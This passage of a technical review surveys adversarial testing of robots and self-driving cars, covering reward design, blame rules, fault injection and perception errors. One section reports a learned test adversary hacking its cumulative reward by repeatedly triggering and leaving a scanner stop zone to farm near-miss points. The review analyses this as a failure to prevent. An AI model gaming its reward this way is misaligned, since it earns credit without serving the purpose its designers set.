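| Overtaking, 2 m | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 20 | 50 |

Without a scanner, every method found every kind. Across the six settings with a scanner, the adversary trained with the maximum reward found 38 out of a possible 54, the one trained with the cumulative reward found 37, and random sampling found 35. The learned adversaries' small advantage comes entirely from the 1.25-metre field, where each found 18 kinds out of 27 and random sampling found 15. With the 2-metre field, the maximum-reward adversary and random sampling each found 20, and the cumulative-reward adversary found 19.

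Huck and colleagues had worried that a learned adversary would settle on one kind of collision and miss the rest, but it didn't. They also argue that finding more collisions of each kind makes detection more reliable. That would help if a tester had time for only a short run, in which random sampling might miss a kind. After 20,000 episodes, though, an engineer who needs one example of each kind gains little from hundreds more. Huck and colleagues give no running times for random sampling, so their results don't show which method finds more collisions per hour.

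### Near misses that paid better than a collision

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way that does not serve the purpose of the test. With the cumulative reward, the worker often did this in four steps:

1. It walked in front of the robot and earned reward for getting close.
2. It entered the scanner field, which triggered an emergency stop.
3. It walked out of the field, so the robot started moving again.
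4. It went back in, and repeated the cycle until the 30 seconds ran out.

In some runs this behaviour stalled the simulation completely. Huck and colleagues added a rule that ended the episode if the worker stayed in the scanner field for a long time without a collision, but this only reduced the problem.

Huck explains that a collision scores more than a near miss but ends the episode, so the worker can collect no further reward. Under the risk formula, each step spent half a metre from a moving robot scores e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61. Without discounting, about 165 such steps add up to as much as a collision that scores 100. The worker scores nothing while the robot is standing still, so if the robot moves only half the time, the worker needs about 330 steps to match the collision.

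Whether that is feasible depends on how long a step lasts, which Huck and colleagues do not report. At 0.05 seconds per step, 165 steps take about eight seconds. At 0.2 seconds, they take 33 seconds, which is longer than the episode. Halving the step length also doubles the reward for each second a worker spends near the robot but leaves the reward for a collision unchanged, so the simulator's step length can change what the adversary learns.

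Discounting also affects whether near misses are worth more than a collision. If each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, a common setting, an endless series of near misses at half a metre is worth only about 61 points, so an immediate collision would be the better choice. Near misses would be worth more only if the discount were less than about 0.6 per cent per step. Huck and colleagues do not give their discount either.

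The reward totals may not be the whole explanation. Without discounting, the worker would earn the most reward by circling the robot for almost 30 seconds and colliding with it at the end. Huck and colleagues don't describe that behaviour. Near misses are easier to find than collisions early in training, so the adversary may have settled on them before it learned to cause collisions.

Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, studied 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. How frequently the agent hacked the reward depended strongly on how often it received one and how closely that reward matched the real goal. Shihab's automatic detectors found about 82 per cent of the cases. Robot testers can use a simpler check, because the oracle already records which episodes failed. If the adversary's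 reward keeps rising but the number of failures doesn't, the adversary is probably hacking the reward.

### Rewarding only the worst moment

With the maximum reward, a worker who passes the robot at half a metre earns 0.61, whether this happens once or a thousand times. A near miss earns at most 1, while a collision earns at least 100. The worker therefore has no reason to repeat a near miss or delay a collision, and Huck and colleagues found no reward hacking in these runs.

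Runs with the maximum reward were also faster. Averaged over the nine settings, they took about 34 hours, compared with 57 hours with the cumulative reward, for the same number of episodes. The time saved ranged from 19 to 61 per cent. It was largest with a scanner, about 46 per cent overall, but was still 25 per cent without one, when the worker could not trigger a scanner stop. Perhaps the worker also loitered near the moving robot in those runs.

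With the maximum reward, the adversary receives no feedback until the episode ends, and then has to work out which of its many steps mattered. The usual theory of reinforcement learning also assumes that rewards add up over time. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) adapted the theory's central equation to the expected maximum for use in drug discovery, where only the best molecule found matters. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) developed a version for environments with randomness, and it outperformed standard methods on two simulated robot tasks.

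*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses another approach, which is to add information to the state. If the adversary can observe its highest risk score so far, the reward at each step can be the amount by which the new score exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the risk scores in an episode are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 150. The rewards are then 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 149.4, which add up to the maximum score, 150. The adversary gets feedback during the episode but no extra reward for repeating a near miss.

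An earlier method also summed the scores from each step, but chose the score so that the worst moment would dominate the sum. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave the adversary a reward of e^(−ρ) − 1 at each step, where ρ is the robustness at that moment. The reward grows exponentially as the violation gets worse, and it is negative whenever the system is safe. If ρ were the distance to the robot in metres, a near miss at half a metre would lower the worker's score by 0.39 points, and 165 of them would lower it by 65 points instead of raising it by 100.

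Akazaki and colleagues used a fixed episode length, so subtracting 1 at each step did not change which episodes scored best. In the factory test, this penalty would change the ranking because episodes can end early. The penalty would discourage circling, but a worker who had not yet found a collision might learn to stand aside and let the robot reach its goal quickly, to stop losing points. Huck and colleagues warn of both problems, as an adversary may collect small rewards for as long as possible or force the episode to end early.

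The method worked well on a simulated car transmission with nine requirements. On five of them, one of the two learning algorithms needed significantly fewer episodes to find a violation than both simulated annealing and cross-entropy sampling. For the requirement that the car stay below a set speed, one learning algorithm found a violation in all 20 attempts, after a median of 63 episodes, while the two sampling methods found none within 200 episodes. Cross-entropy sampling did better on a requirement about gear changes, perhaps because gears take only a few discrete values.

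A search rewarded only for the highest risk in each episode can still settle on the wrong behaviour. In his dissertation, Huck also tested six simulated robot cells into which he had deliberately introduced safety flaws. He used tree search rather than a trained policy, and counted only the highest risk of each episode. Random sampling missed the flaw in 7 of 60 runs, and tree search missed it in one. In that run, a safety mat protected the front of the cell but not its sides. The search kept sending the worker round the right-hand side, where the robot moved too slowly to cause a dangerous collision, and never found the one on the left.

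### Beyond one simulated robot

Huck and colleagues tested a single system and don't claim that their findings hold in general. They also defined the kinds of collision by hand, so a finer classification might show larger differences between the methods. They suggest using a clustering algorithm instead, or rewarding the adversary for collisions unlike its earlier ones.

The test covered design faults but not random errors, such as a camera system that places the worker 20 centimetres from the true position. The virtual worker could also go from standing still to full walking speed in one step, so some collisions may be too sudden to be realistic. The reward did not account for how likely each collision was, so engineers would have to judge which ones to worry about.

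Training an adversary can also go badly. In *Falsification of Robot Safety Systems using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a similar project with the robot manufacturer ABB, Andersson and Kara trained a virtual person to collide with a robot arm surrounded by slow-down and stop zones. The adversary found collisions at one workstation, but the training was unstable and very sensitive to its settings, and they had to retune it for others.

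Tests of mobile robots in 2025 and 2026 mostly made the surroundings difficult in other ways. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) used a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to script how people behave around a warehouse robot. *RoboVAST* (2026) tested Nav2, a widely used navigation package, on several maps, because some failures depend on the building's layout and Nav2's own system tests use only one map.

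*PopNavShift* (2026) varied the pedestrians instead. It used a language model to turn 600 invented personas into walking habits, then compared three controllers for navigating around people in 7,488 runs. Changing only the pedestrians' time pressure reversed 8.6 per cent of the rankings between controllers when they were ranked by the robot's travel time, and 22.4 per cent when they were ranked by the average delay to pedestrians. A test with one fixed type of pedestrian could therefore favour the wrong controller. These pedestrians do not try to cause a collision, so they are better suited to measuring everyday performance than to finding a gap between two scanner fields.

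Few of these tests check whether a simulated failure also happens on the real machine. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) checked this for a small rover that steers by camera. They used evolutionary search to find patches of noise that made the rover fail when added to its camera images, then tried a sample of them on the physical rover. Patches that caused a failure in simulation nearly always caused one on the real rover too (a precision of 0.95). But only about two thirds of the patches that made the real rover fail had also caused a failure in simulation. The figures could be quite different for collisions with people, which depend on braking, floor grip and how a person moves.

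*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) used human opponents to test five controllers on a real four-legged robot, in a game where one side tries to get past the other. When the robot was attacking, two controllers stayed safe in only 30 to 60 per cent of trials, and a third broke the safety rules in every trial. The human opponents improvised strategies that had not appeared in the controllers' training, though a person cannot repeat an encounter 20,000 times.

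## When does a crash show a fault in the robot?

A strong enough adversary can make any robot fail, so a crash in a test is weak evidence of a fault unless the robot could reasonably have avoided the crash.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most likely failure, but that failure may not be the robot's fault. When a car drives carefully, the most likely crash may be one in which a pedestrian walks into it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 failures that AST found in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. A pedestrian caused all 25. Typically, the lead car had stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

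### Blame as part of the reward

Corso and colleagues changed the reward so that a collision counts only if the car drove improperly beforehand. They took their definition of "improperly" from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions would occur if everyone followed them. In simplified form, RSS judges a car like this:

1. At every time step, it gives a minimum safe distance along the road and another across it.
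2. The situation is dangerous once both distances are too short.
3. The car then has a set response time, after which it must brake at no less than a set rate until the situation is safe again.
4. Every time step in which the car fails to do so is improper.

For a car that approaches a person in its lane at speed *v*, the safe distance along the road is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b*,

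where *t* is the response time, *a* is the most the car may accelerate during that time, and *b* is the braking it must then apply.

Let *f* be the fraction of time steps in which the car behaved improperly. Under the new reward, the adversary receives 0 for a collision in which *f* exceeds a chosen threshold. It receives a large penalty that depends on *f* if the run ends in any other way, and unlikely disturbances still reduce its reward at every step. The printed formula makes the penalty larger when the car drove worse. This is probably a sign error, since Corso and colleagues assume that worse driving brings a run closer to a collision.

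They trained one adversary with each reward in a simpler test with one car and one pedestrian, and sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the time steps.

These verdicts depend on the numbers in the formula. Corso and colleagues set the required braking to 0.7 g and the response time to zero, because their simulated car reacts without delay. At 25 miles per hour, the safe distance is then 9.1 metres. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car starts braking half a second later, with 6.4 metres left, and hits her. The car is at fault, because it should have been braking from 9.1 metres. If the response time were set to half a second instead, the safe distance would be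 15.6 metres. The situation would then be dangerous as soon as she stepped out, and the car would not be at fault, because it braked within the time allowed.

RSS can also assign fault to the car for something the adversary did. In an example from Corso and colleagues, the car never stopped for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it, because the adversary had added errors to the car's sensor readings. Whether that is a fault in the car depends on whether real sensors make such errors.

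Rewarding variety also helped expose faults in the cars, even without a blame term. In the test with two cars, Corso and colleagues gave the adversary extra reward for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. The pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in four others the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the lead car too closely.

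### Limits on how the adversary can drive

Testers can also restrict the adversary's movements. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020), the adversary drove a car ahead of the one under test on a straight motorway. It could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and its speed had to stay within a set range. It could not alter the other car's sensor readings. Its reward at each step was 1/*h*, capped at 100, where *h* is the headway, the time the following car would take to cover the gap.

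Kuutti and colleagues tested two neural networks meant to keep a car two seconds behind the one in front. One had learned by imitating examples of driving and the other by reinforcement learning. For each network and each speed range, they trained five adversaries for 2,500 episodes each.

| Lead car's speed (m/s) | Imitation network: average collisions per 2,500 episodes | Reinforcement learning network: average collisions per 2,500 episodes |
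|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

In total, the imitation network crashed 11,227 times and the other network 16 times. Neither had crashed in ten hours of earlier simulated driving behind a lead car that followed hand-designed manoeuvres. In those tests the imitation network had looked safer, with a minimum headway of 1.7 seconds compared with 1.1 seconds for the other network.

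The crashes revealed a flaw in the imitation network. Whenever the headway was above two seconds, it accelerated to close the gap, even if the car in front was already braking and the gap was shrinking fast. One adversary learned to speed up and slow down repeatedly until the follower was rushing to catch up, and then brake as hard as it could.

A driver who runs into the back of a braking car is normally at fault, and the other network's record suggests that these crashes were avoidable. The comparison is inexact because each network faced adversaries trained against it. A more direct check would be to replay the manoeuvres that defeated one network and see whether the other avoids crashing.

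Limits on single actions also allow strange sequences of actions. Each burst of acceleration was ordinary, but few drivers would keep alternating like this to lure the car behind. The limits may also have been unfair on slippery roads. Some episodes used a friction coefficient of 0.4, at which tyres can slow a car at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. If the lead car could still brake at 6 metres per second squared there, the follower could not match it.

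### An adversary that also has to drive well

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, discouraged reckless driving through the reward. Their adversary also drove the car in front, on a two-lane motorway. At each step its reward was the sum of a driving term and an adversarial term. The driving term rewarded high speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. The adversarial term was

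- negative if the adversary was pulling away from the car behind
- slightly negative if it was changing lanes
- 1/(1 + *d*) otherwise, where *d* is the distance between the cars.

A collision earned the adversary a bonus proportional to the reward it had already collected. The episode ended if the tested car overtook the adversary, so the adversary could not ram it from behind.

The tested car, driven by a neural network, almost never crashed when following an ordinary rule-based driver. It crashed in 95 per cent of episodes on average when following the trained adversaries, and in 39 per cent when following one that chose actions at random.

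The 39 per cent suggests that the starting positions made crashes easy. The cars began only 0.5 to 2 metres apart at motorway speed, and each chose one action per second. At 25 metres per second, a car covers two metres in less than a tenth of a second.

Even so, the crashes were avoidable. Doreste and colleagues retrained the car against the adversary, and it then avoided all collisions in its tests by slowing to 20 metres per second, the lowest speed in the simulator. This works partly because the car in front can't go any slower, whereas on a real motorway it could stop. Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that protection against a driver the car might never meet may not justify losing so much speed. Whether a crash was avoidable therefore depends partly on how much speed the car should give up to avoid it.

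The balance between the two terms is itself a choice. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, let the tester set it with an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees. The adversary's reward is

sin α × (adversarial reward) + cos α × (reward for efficient driving),

plus terms for collisions and for breaking driving norms. At 0 degrees the adversary only tries to drive efficiently, and at 45 degrees the two rewards have equal weight. Because the network receives α as an input, one adversary can cover the whole range, and a tester could raise α gradually to see where the car starts to fail. But 45 degrees does not correspond to any known proportion of real drivers, so the scale is useful mainly for comparing cars under the same adversary.

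### Counting only valid failures

A driving term only makes bad driving costly, and an adversary will still drive badly if the crash pays enough. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, instead wrote explicit rules in temporal logic for which crashes count. A collision is invalid if, at any time before it, the adversary

- cut in ahead of the tested car at less than the safe distance
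- braked ahead of it in the same lane at less than the safe distance
- accelerated behind it in the same lane.

For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance in metres is

*d* = (*v*₂² − *v*₁²)/10 + 0.2*v*₂ + 5,

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the car in front and the car behind, in metres per second. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the car behind reacts in 0.2 seconds. If both are travelling at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. By this standard, an adversary that began two metres ahead in the same lane, as in the tests by Doreste and colleagues, could not brake at once and cause a valid failure.

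The adversary earns 30 points for a valid failure. For an invalid failure, it loses 0.2 points for each metre it was too close when it began the unsafe manoeuvre. It also earns up to one point per step for being closer than the safe distance, to guide it towards a collision.

Dynasto uses 3,000 of its 4,000 test runs to train this adversary. In the other 1,000, it replays the actions that caused failures while a genetic algorithm varies the cars' starting positions, lanes and speeds. The algorithm repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising tests. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two driving networks from work by Doreste and colleagues. With the same number of runs, Dynasto found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the trained adversary alone.

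An adversary trained with the reward designed by Doreste and colleagues found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all of the adversary's actions before the run began. Reacting to the tested car therefore helped less than searching for the right kind of crash. The comparison favours the genetic algorithm, though, because that reward was not designed around these validity rules. With a reward based on the rules, the learned adversary did better than the genetic algorithm.

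For each network, Dynasto found about 200 distinct failures, which Humeniuk and colleagues grouped into about 12 patterns. In some, the tested car changed lanes into a car beside it or cut in too close in front of another. In others, it failed to brake when the car in front slowed down. Videos of representative cases confirmed that the tested car had driven unsafely.

The rules can also discard real faults. As written, the braking rule applies no matter which car closed the gap. If the tested car tailgates the adversary and hits it when the adversary brakes, the collision counts as invalid, although most people would blame the tested car. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 runs they had labelled by hand, and tested only encounters between two cars in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

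### Failure rates from different adversaries

Testers often report the robot's failure rate, but that rate depends on the adversary as much as on the robot. Weng, Castillo and colleagues tested two decision-making modules for cars against five lead cars, with 1,000 runs for each pairing of module and lead car, in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (2022). One module could change lanes to avoid a collision and the other could only brake.

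| Behaviour of the lead car | Failures: module that can change lanes | Failures: module that only brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Brakes to a stop | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Cuts in from the next lane, then brakes | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Predicts the tested car's path and moves into it | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Follows a neural network trained to cause rear-end collisions | 40.7% | 41.0% |

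The choice of adversary changed the failure rate about tenfold, while the choice of module changed it less than twofold. The adversary also affected how the modules compared. The ability to change lanes nearly halved the failures behind a car that brakes to a stop, but made almost no difference against the trained network.

Starting conditions also matter. Failures occurred in 3.9 per cent of runs even when the lead car did nothing unusual. Weng and colleagues drew gaps and speeds at random from wide ranges, so some runs probably began too close and too fast for any driver to avoid a collision.

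An adversary that causes more failures can still miss some that a milder one would find. In one case, the lead car began in the next lane, 10 metres ahead of the tested car and 15 metres per second faster. With the trained network driving, the lead car cut in and braked too early, and the tested car stopped safely. The scripted car, which cuts in and then brakes, waited longer and caused a crash. For the module that can change lanes, about 7 per cent of the possible starting positions were safe against the trained network but not against the scripted car, and about 32 per cent were safe against the scripted car but not against the trained network.

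Weng and colleagues propose a stricter definition of aggressiveness. One adversary is more aggressive than another if every starting position that is safe against it is also safe against the other, and the other has additional safe positions. To test whether a set of positions is safe, they start runs at random from within it and check that the car neither crashes nor leaves the set. For 99.99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of runs would do so, they need

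ln(0.0001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 917

successful runs in a row. By this definition, a lead car that brakes to a stop is more aggressive than one that keeps its speed, and one that cuts in and brakes is more aggressive still. The three adversaries with the highest failure rates have no order at all, because each causes crashes from positions where the others don't. The definition makes it possible to compare testers, but it doesn't tell an engineer how aggressive a test ought to be.

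The same problem appears with legged robots. Weng and colleagues tested two walking controllers on a simulated two-legged robot, Cassie, by pushing it. With one controller, at one walking speed, the robot withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell at 10, so the size of a push is not a reliable measure of how hard the test is. That controller was also especially weak against pushes from the rear left, so a search that began with those pushes would find its failures quickly but would be less efficient against the other controller.

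Weng and colleagues prove that, averaged over every conceivable robot, all ways of ordering a search through the same starting positions and actions are equally efficient. They assume that every possible response to a push or a braking car is equally likely. They acknowledge that real robots obey physics and real cars follow traffic rules. Adversaries can therefore still beat random search in practice, but an adversary that works well against one robot may work badly against another.

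### Staying close to real traffic

A crash is also of little use if no real driver would cause it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, an adversary that adapts to the driving software but stays close to ordinary traffic. It starts from a model that has learned how other cars usually move. The ideal adversary would choose a path *Y* for the other car with a probability proportional to

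*p*(*Y*) × e^(−*J*(*Y*)/τ),

where *p*(*Y*) is how likely the path is in ordinary traffic, *J*(*Y*) is the total reward the driving software would earn if the other car took it, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose a sharp cut-in happens 1 per cent of the time and lowers the software's reward by 10 points. At a temperature of 5, the adversary would cut in about 7 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, it would do so more than 99 per cent of the time.

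ADV-0 approximates this in a cycle. The traffic model generates several paths, and a quick geometric calculation estimates *J* for each by comparing it with the software's recent paths. One path is chosen for the next scenario, with more damaging paths more likely to be picked. The traffic model is then trained on pairs of paths to make the more damaging one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its original version. The driving software trains on the scenarios, and as it improves, the traffic model adapts to target its remaining weaknesses.

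In scenarios based on recorded traffic, ADV-0 made a rule-based driver crash in 45.8 per cent of cases and a driver trained by reinforcement learning in 40.7 per cent. They crashed in 19.0 and 16.8 per cent of cases when the other cars followed their recorded paths. A cruder adversary using fixed heuristics caused more crashes than ADV-0, at 74.7 and 69.6 per cent. ADV-0's paths were less likely than those of CAT, an earlier method, but scored about the same on a measure of physical realism.

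Plausible behaviour can still make an unfair test, since real drivers sometimes cut in so late that nobody could stop. When the tested car only replayed its recorded path and could not react, ADV-0 caused a crash in 91.1 per cent of cases. The rate was much lower for the trained driver, which suggests that a car that reacts can avoid many of these crashes. This comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining crashes a better driver would have avoided.

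Because *J* also includes progress and comfort, ADV-0 finds failures other than collisions, such as a car that stalls at a junction. Blame is harder to assign in these cases, because waiting for a car that blocks the way may be the right decision.

Drivers trained with ADV-0 did better when its temperature was 0.1 than when it was close to zero, where ADV-0 nearly always chose the most damaging path. Across five kinds of test traffic, drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0 per cent of cases on average, compared with 27.9 per cent for those trained with CAT and 32.0 per cent for those trained only on recorded traffic.

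### Real defects in unfair scenarios

Unfair crashes can still expose a defect, which is a good argument against throwing them out. A court might blame the pedestrian who stepped off the kerb in the test by Koren and colleagues, but the software still needed fixing because it ignored anyone on the pavement. Koren and colleagues themselves say that their driving model is not safe.

Even an unavoidable collision can reveal a fault. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 miles per hour. Braking at 0.7 g, the car needs 9.1 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid hitting her. It hits her at about 3.9 metres per second if it brakes at once, but at about 7.8 metres per second if a delay in perception makes it brake 0.3 seconds later. A test that counts only avoidable collisions would discard both runs and miss the delay.

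A crash shows a defect if better software would have done better in the same situation, whereas blame depends on who broke a rule. Testers can check for a defect by rerunning the scenario with another controller. For a legged robot this is often the only option, because there are no rules like traffic laws for how hard a passer-by may push it. If one of Cassie's controllers stays upright under a push that topples the other, the fall was avoidable. The substitute controller must also do the job properly, because it could otherwise succeed the way the retrained car did, by driving as slowly as it could. If every available controller fails, the scenario may be impossible, or the controllers may share the same weakness.

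Blame terms are most useful while the adversary is still learning. Without them, it may spend the whole search producing crashes in which pedestrians walk into stopped cars. After the search, a tester loses little by keeping the invalid failures and sorting them by how much better another controller did.

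## How can a test be aimed at one module?

An engineer who finds an avoidable crash knows that the software needs fixing, but not which part. A tester can target one module from the start in three ways.

- Run the module alone. The tester has to supply realistic inputs and recognise a bad output without seeing what the robot would do with it.
- Run the whole robot, but corrupt the signals that enter or leave the module. The result means little unless such signals could occur in practice.
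- Run the whole robot undisturbed and measure the module's own error, as *MoDitector* (2025) does with self-driving software, which requires a correct answer to compare each output with.

All of these need a boundary between modules, so they don't apply directly to a controller that is a single neural network.

### Running a flight-path predictor alone

An aircraft's flight management system includes a trajectory predictor, which turns a list of waypoints into a detailed path of straight lines and turns. The rest of the system uses the path to command the autopilot. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss and colleagues tested a predictor from a commercial system still in development, without the autopilot or a simulated aircraft. They used tree search to choose the waypoints and the wind at each one, for flights from San Francisco to Los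 Angeles.

The oracle used only the geometric fact that a turn of radius *r* through an angle α has length α*r*. A run failed if the predictor's length differed from this by more than 10 feet. The predictor takes a complete flight plan as input, so the search treated each waypoint as a step and ran the predictor only once the plan was complete.

| Source of flight plans | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run |
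|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

Tree search's lead over random sampling is smaller than it looks from the totals. It found its first failure only about twice as fast, then produced thousands of variations on what it had found. Many of the failures involved the same waypoint twice in a row, but only tree search found failures with two different waypoints close together. In one, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

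The database routes produced no failures, so the fault may occur only with waypoint layouts that published routes avoid. Moss and colleagues also note that they would have to run each failure through the full flight management system to learn whether it affects the flight.

### Rain on a laser scanner

Perception is harder to test alone because it is itself a chain of modules. A detector finds objects in each laser scan, a tracker links them from scan to scan, and a predictor forecasts where they will go. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) ran such a chain on recordings of 123 real drives in clear weather. The test had no planner and no car that could crash, so the adversary tried to cause errors in the software's estimate of the traffic. It used tree search and the usual reward of adaptive stress testing, which favours likely disturbances.

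In a small demonstration, the adversary could delete laser points from one car. The disturbance model gave each point a 10 per cent chance of going missing, so each extra deletion made the disturbance nine times less likely. The search found that deleting 15 points from a single scan nearly reversed the car's detected heading, which made the car's predicted path go the wrong way. ISO, an older attack that treats each scan separately, deleted 112 points and hid the car completely.

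For the main test, a physical model of rain removed points, blurred distances and added false reflections. The table shows the share of recordings in which each method found a failure.

| Failures counted | Rain (mm per hour) | Tree search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking or prediction | 20 to 40 | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| Tracking or prediction | 5 to 15 | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| Prediction only | 5 to 15 | 29.3% | 21.9% |

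Tree search took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60, so part of tree search's advantage in light rain might disappear if both had the same time. ISO found failures in 69.1 per cent of recordings, but it removed about 8 per cent of the laser points on the affected car, compared with about 0.04 per cent for tree search in heavy rain.

A tester can choose which module's output to check, but the error may still have started earlier in the pipeline. When Delecki and colleagues counted failures in both tracking and prediction, every failure they found was in tracking, because the predictor has nothing to forecast once the tracker loses a car. They had to ignore tracking failures to find any in prediction. Even then, the predictor may not have been at fault. In one example, rain made a neighbouring car appear to be turning right, so the predictor reasonably forecast that it would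 cut in.

### A learned adversary that corrupts a sensor reading

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a signal or component to see how the rest of the system responds. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, recommends it. The ASTAA tests injected faults by putting invalid values into robots' messages. Testers usually pick the fault and its timing at random or from experience. In *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection* (2020), Moradi, Oakes and colleagues trained an agent to pick them.

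The system under test was an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. It combines radar and camera data to locate the car ahead and takes its own speed from another sensor. In the simulation, a car cut in and later moved back to its own lane. The agent was set up like this:

- It observed the tested car's acceleration and its distance from the car ahead.
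- It chose a false value for the speed reading to stick at, and the moment when the fault would begin.
- Its reward at time *t* was (10/*x*)² + 0.1*v* − *t*, where *x* is the distance to the car ahead, capped at 200 metres, and *v* is the tested car's speed.

The distance term adds 0.25 points at 20 metres and 25 points at 2 metres, so it gives the agent little guidance until the cars are close. The speed term helps earlier, and the agent found fewer critical faults without it. The time term was meant to encourage early faults. However, it makes no difference if every run lasts equally long, and the same is true of the constant penalty that Akazaki and colleagues used. The formula also divides by zero when the cars touch, so a working version needs a minimum distance.

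The agent learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. Moradi and colleagues then looked at the episodes with the highest rewards and took the fault value and start time that appeared most often in one of them. They reran the simulation with that fixed fault to confirm the danger.

In 100 simulations, the agent found 19 critical faults and random injection found 3. A fault could count as critical if the car came closer than the safe distance, even without a crash. The agent found its first critical fault after 3 simulations, while random injection took an average of 15. A network has learned very little after three simulations, so the agent's early find was probably luck. The totals are better evidence, but they leave out the work of designing and tuning the agent, which Moradi and colleagues describe as trial and error.

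Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary here. The final test case is only two numbers, a speed and a time, so the agent has no use for reacting during a run, and a simple search might work as well.

Later work restricts what such an agent may choose. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) uses a fault-injection agent to train connected cars that merge onto a motorway. The agent chooses only the size of the error, while which car misperceives which neighbour is random. The agent is meant to expose the cars to serious faults, because random injection might teach them to handle only minor ones.

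Testers can also find out which kinds of error matter without using a learned agent. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) defined six kinds of false perception by hand and inserted them between perception and control in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. They compared these with 8,695 undisturbed crossings. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars closer together but did not significantly increase collisions. These results rank the errors by how harmful they are when they occur, but a developer would still need to know how often the real perception module makes each one.

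### False perceptions that score well

Developers usually score a perception module by how closely its list of objects matches the real scene. A high score should mean that the planner can drive safely. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for exceptions, which they call adversarial perception errors, by searching for the highest perception score at which the car still crashes.

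They did not train a policy. Their search has three steps:

1. Hide one other vehicle from the software for the whole run, and see whether the car crashes. Repeat for each vehicle.
2. For each vehicle that matters, shorten the hidden period as far as possible while the car still crashes.
3. Make random changes that restore some of the missing detections, with small errors in position and angle. Keep a change only if the perception score rises and the car still crashes.

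The table shows the results for two planners, one tested on the first two scenarios and the other on the rest. The score in this version penalised long gaps in detection.

| Scenario | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Average position error after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m |
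| Overtaking a parked car | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a crash. In most of the crashes the search found, perception scored above the 99th percentile of what a modern detector achieved on real recordings, so a developer who looked only at the score would have judged the perception excellent.

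The false detections went through a tracker before reaching the planner, and in some cases the tracker was the weak point. In those cases, the search had learned to shift the detections a little at a time so that the tracker followed them off course. Corrupting one interface therefore tests every module after it.

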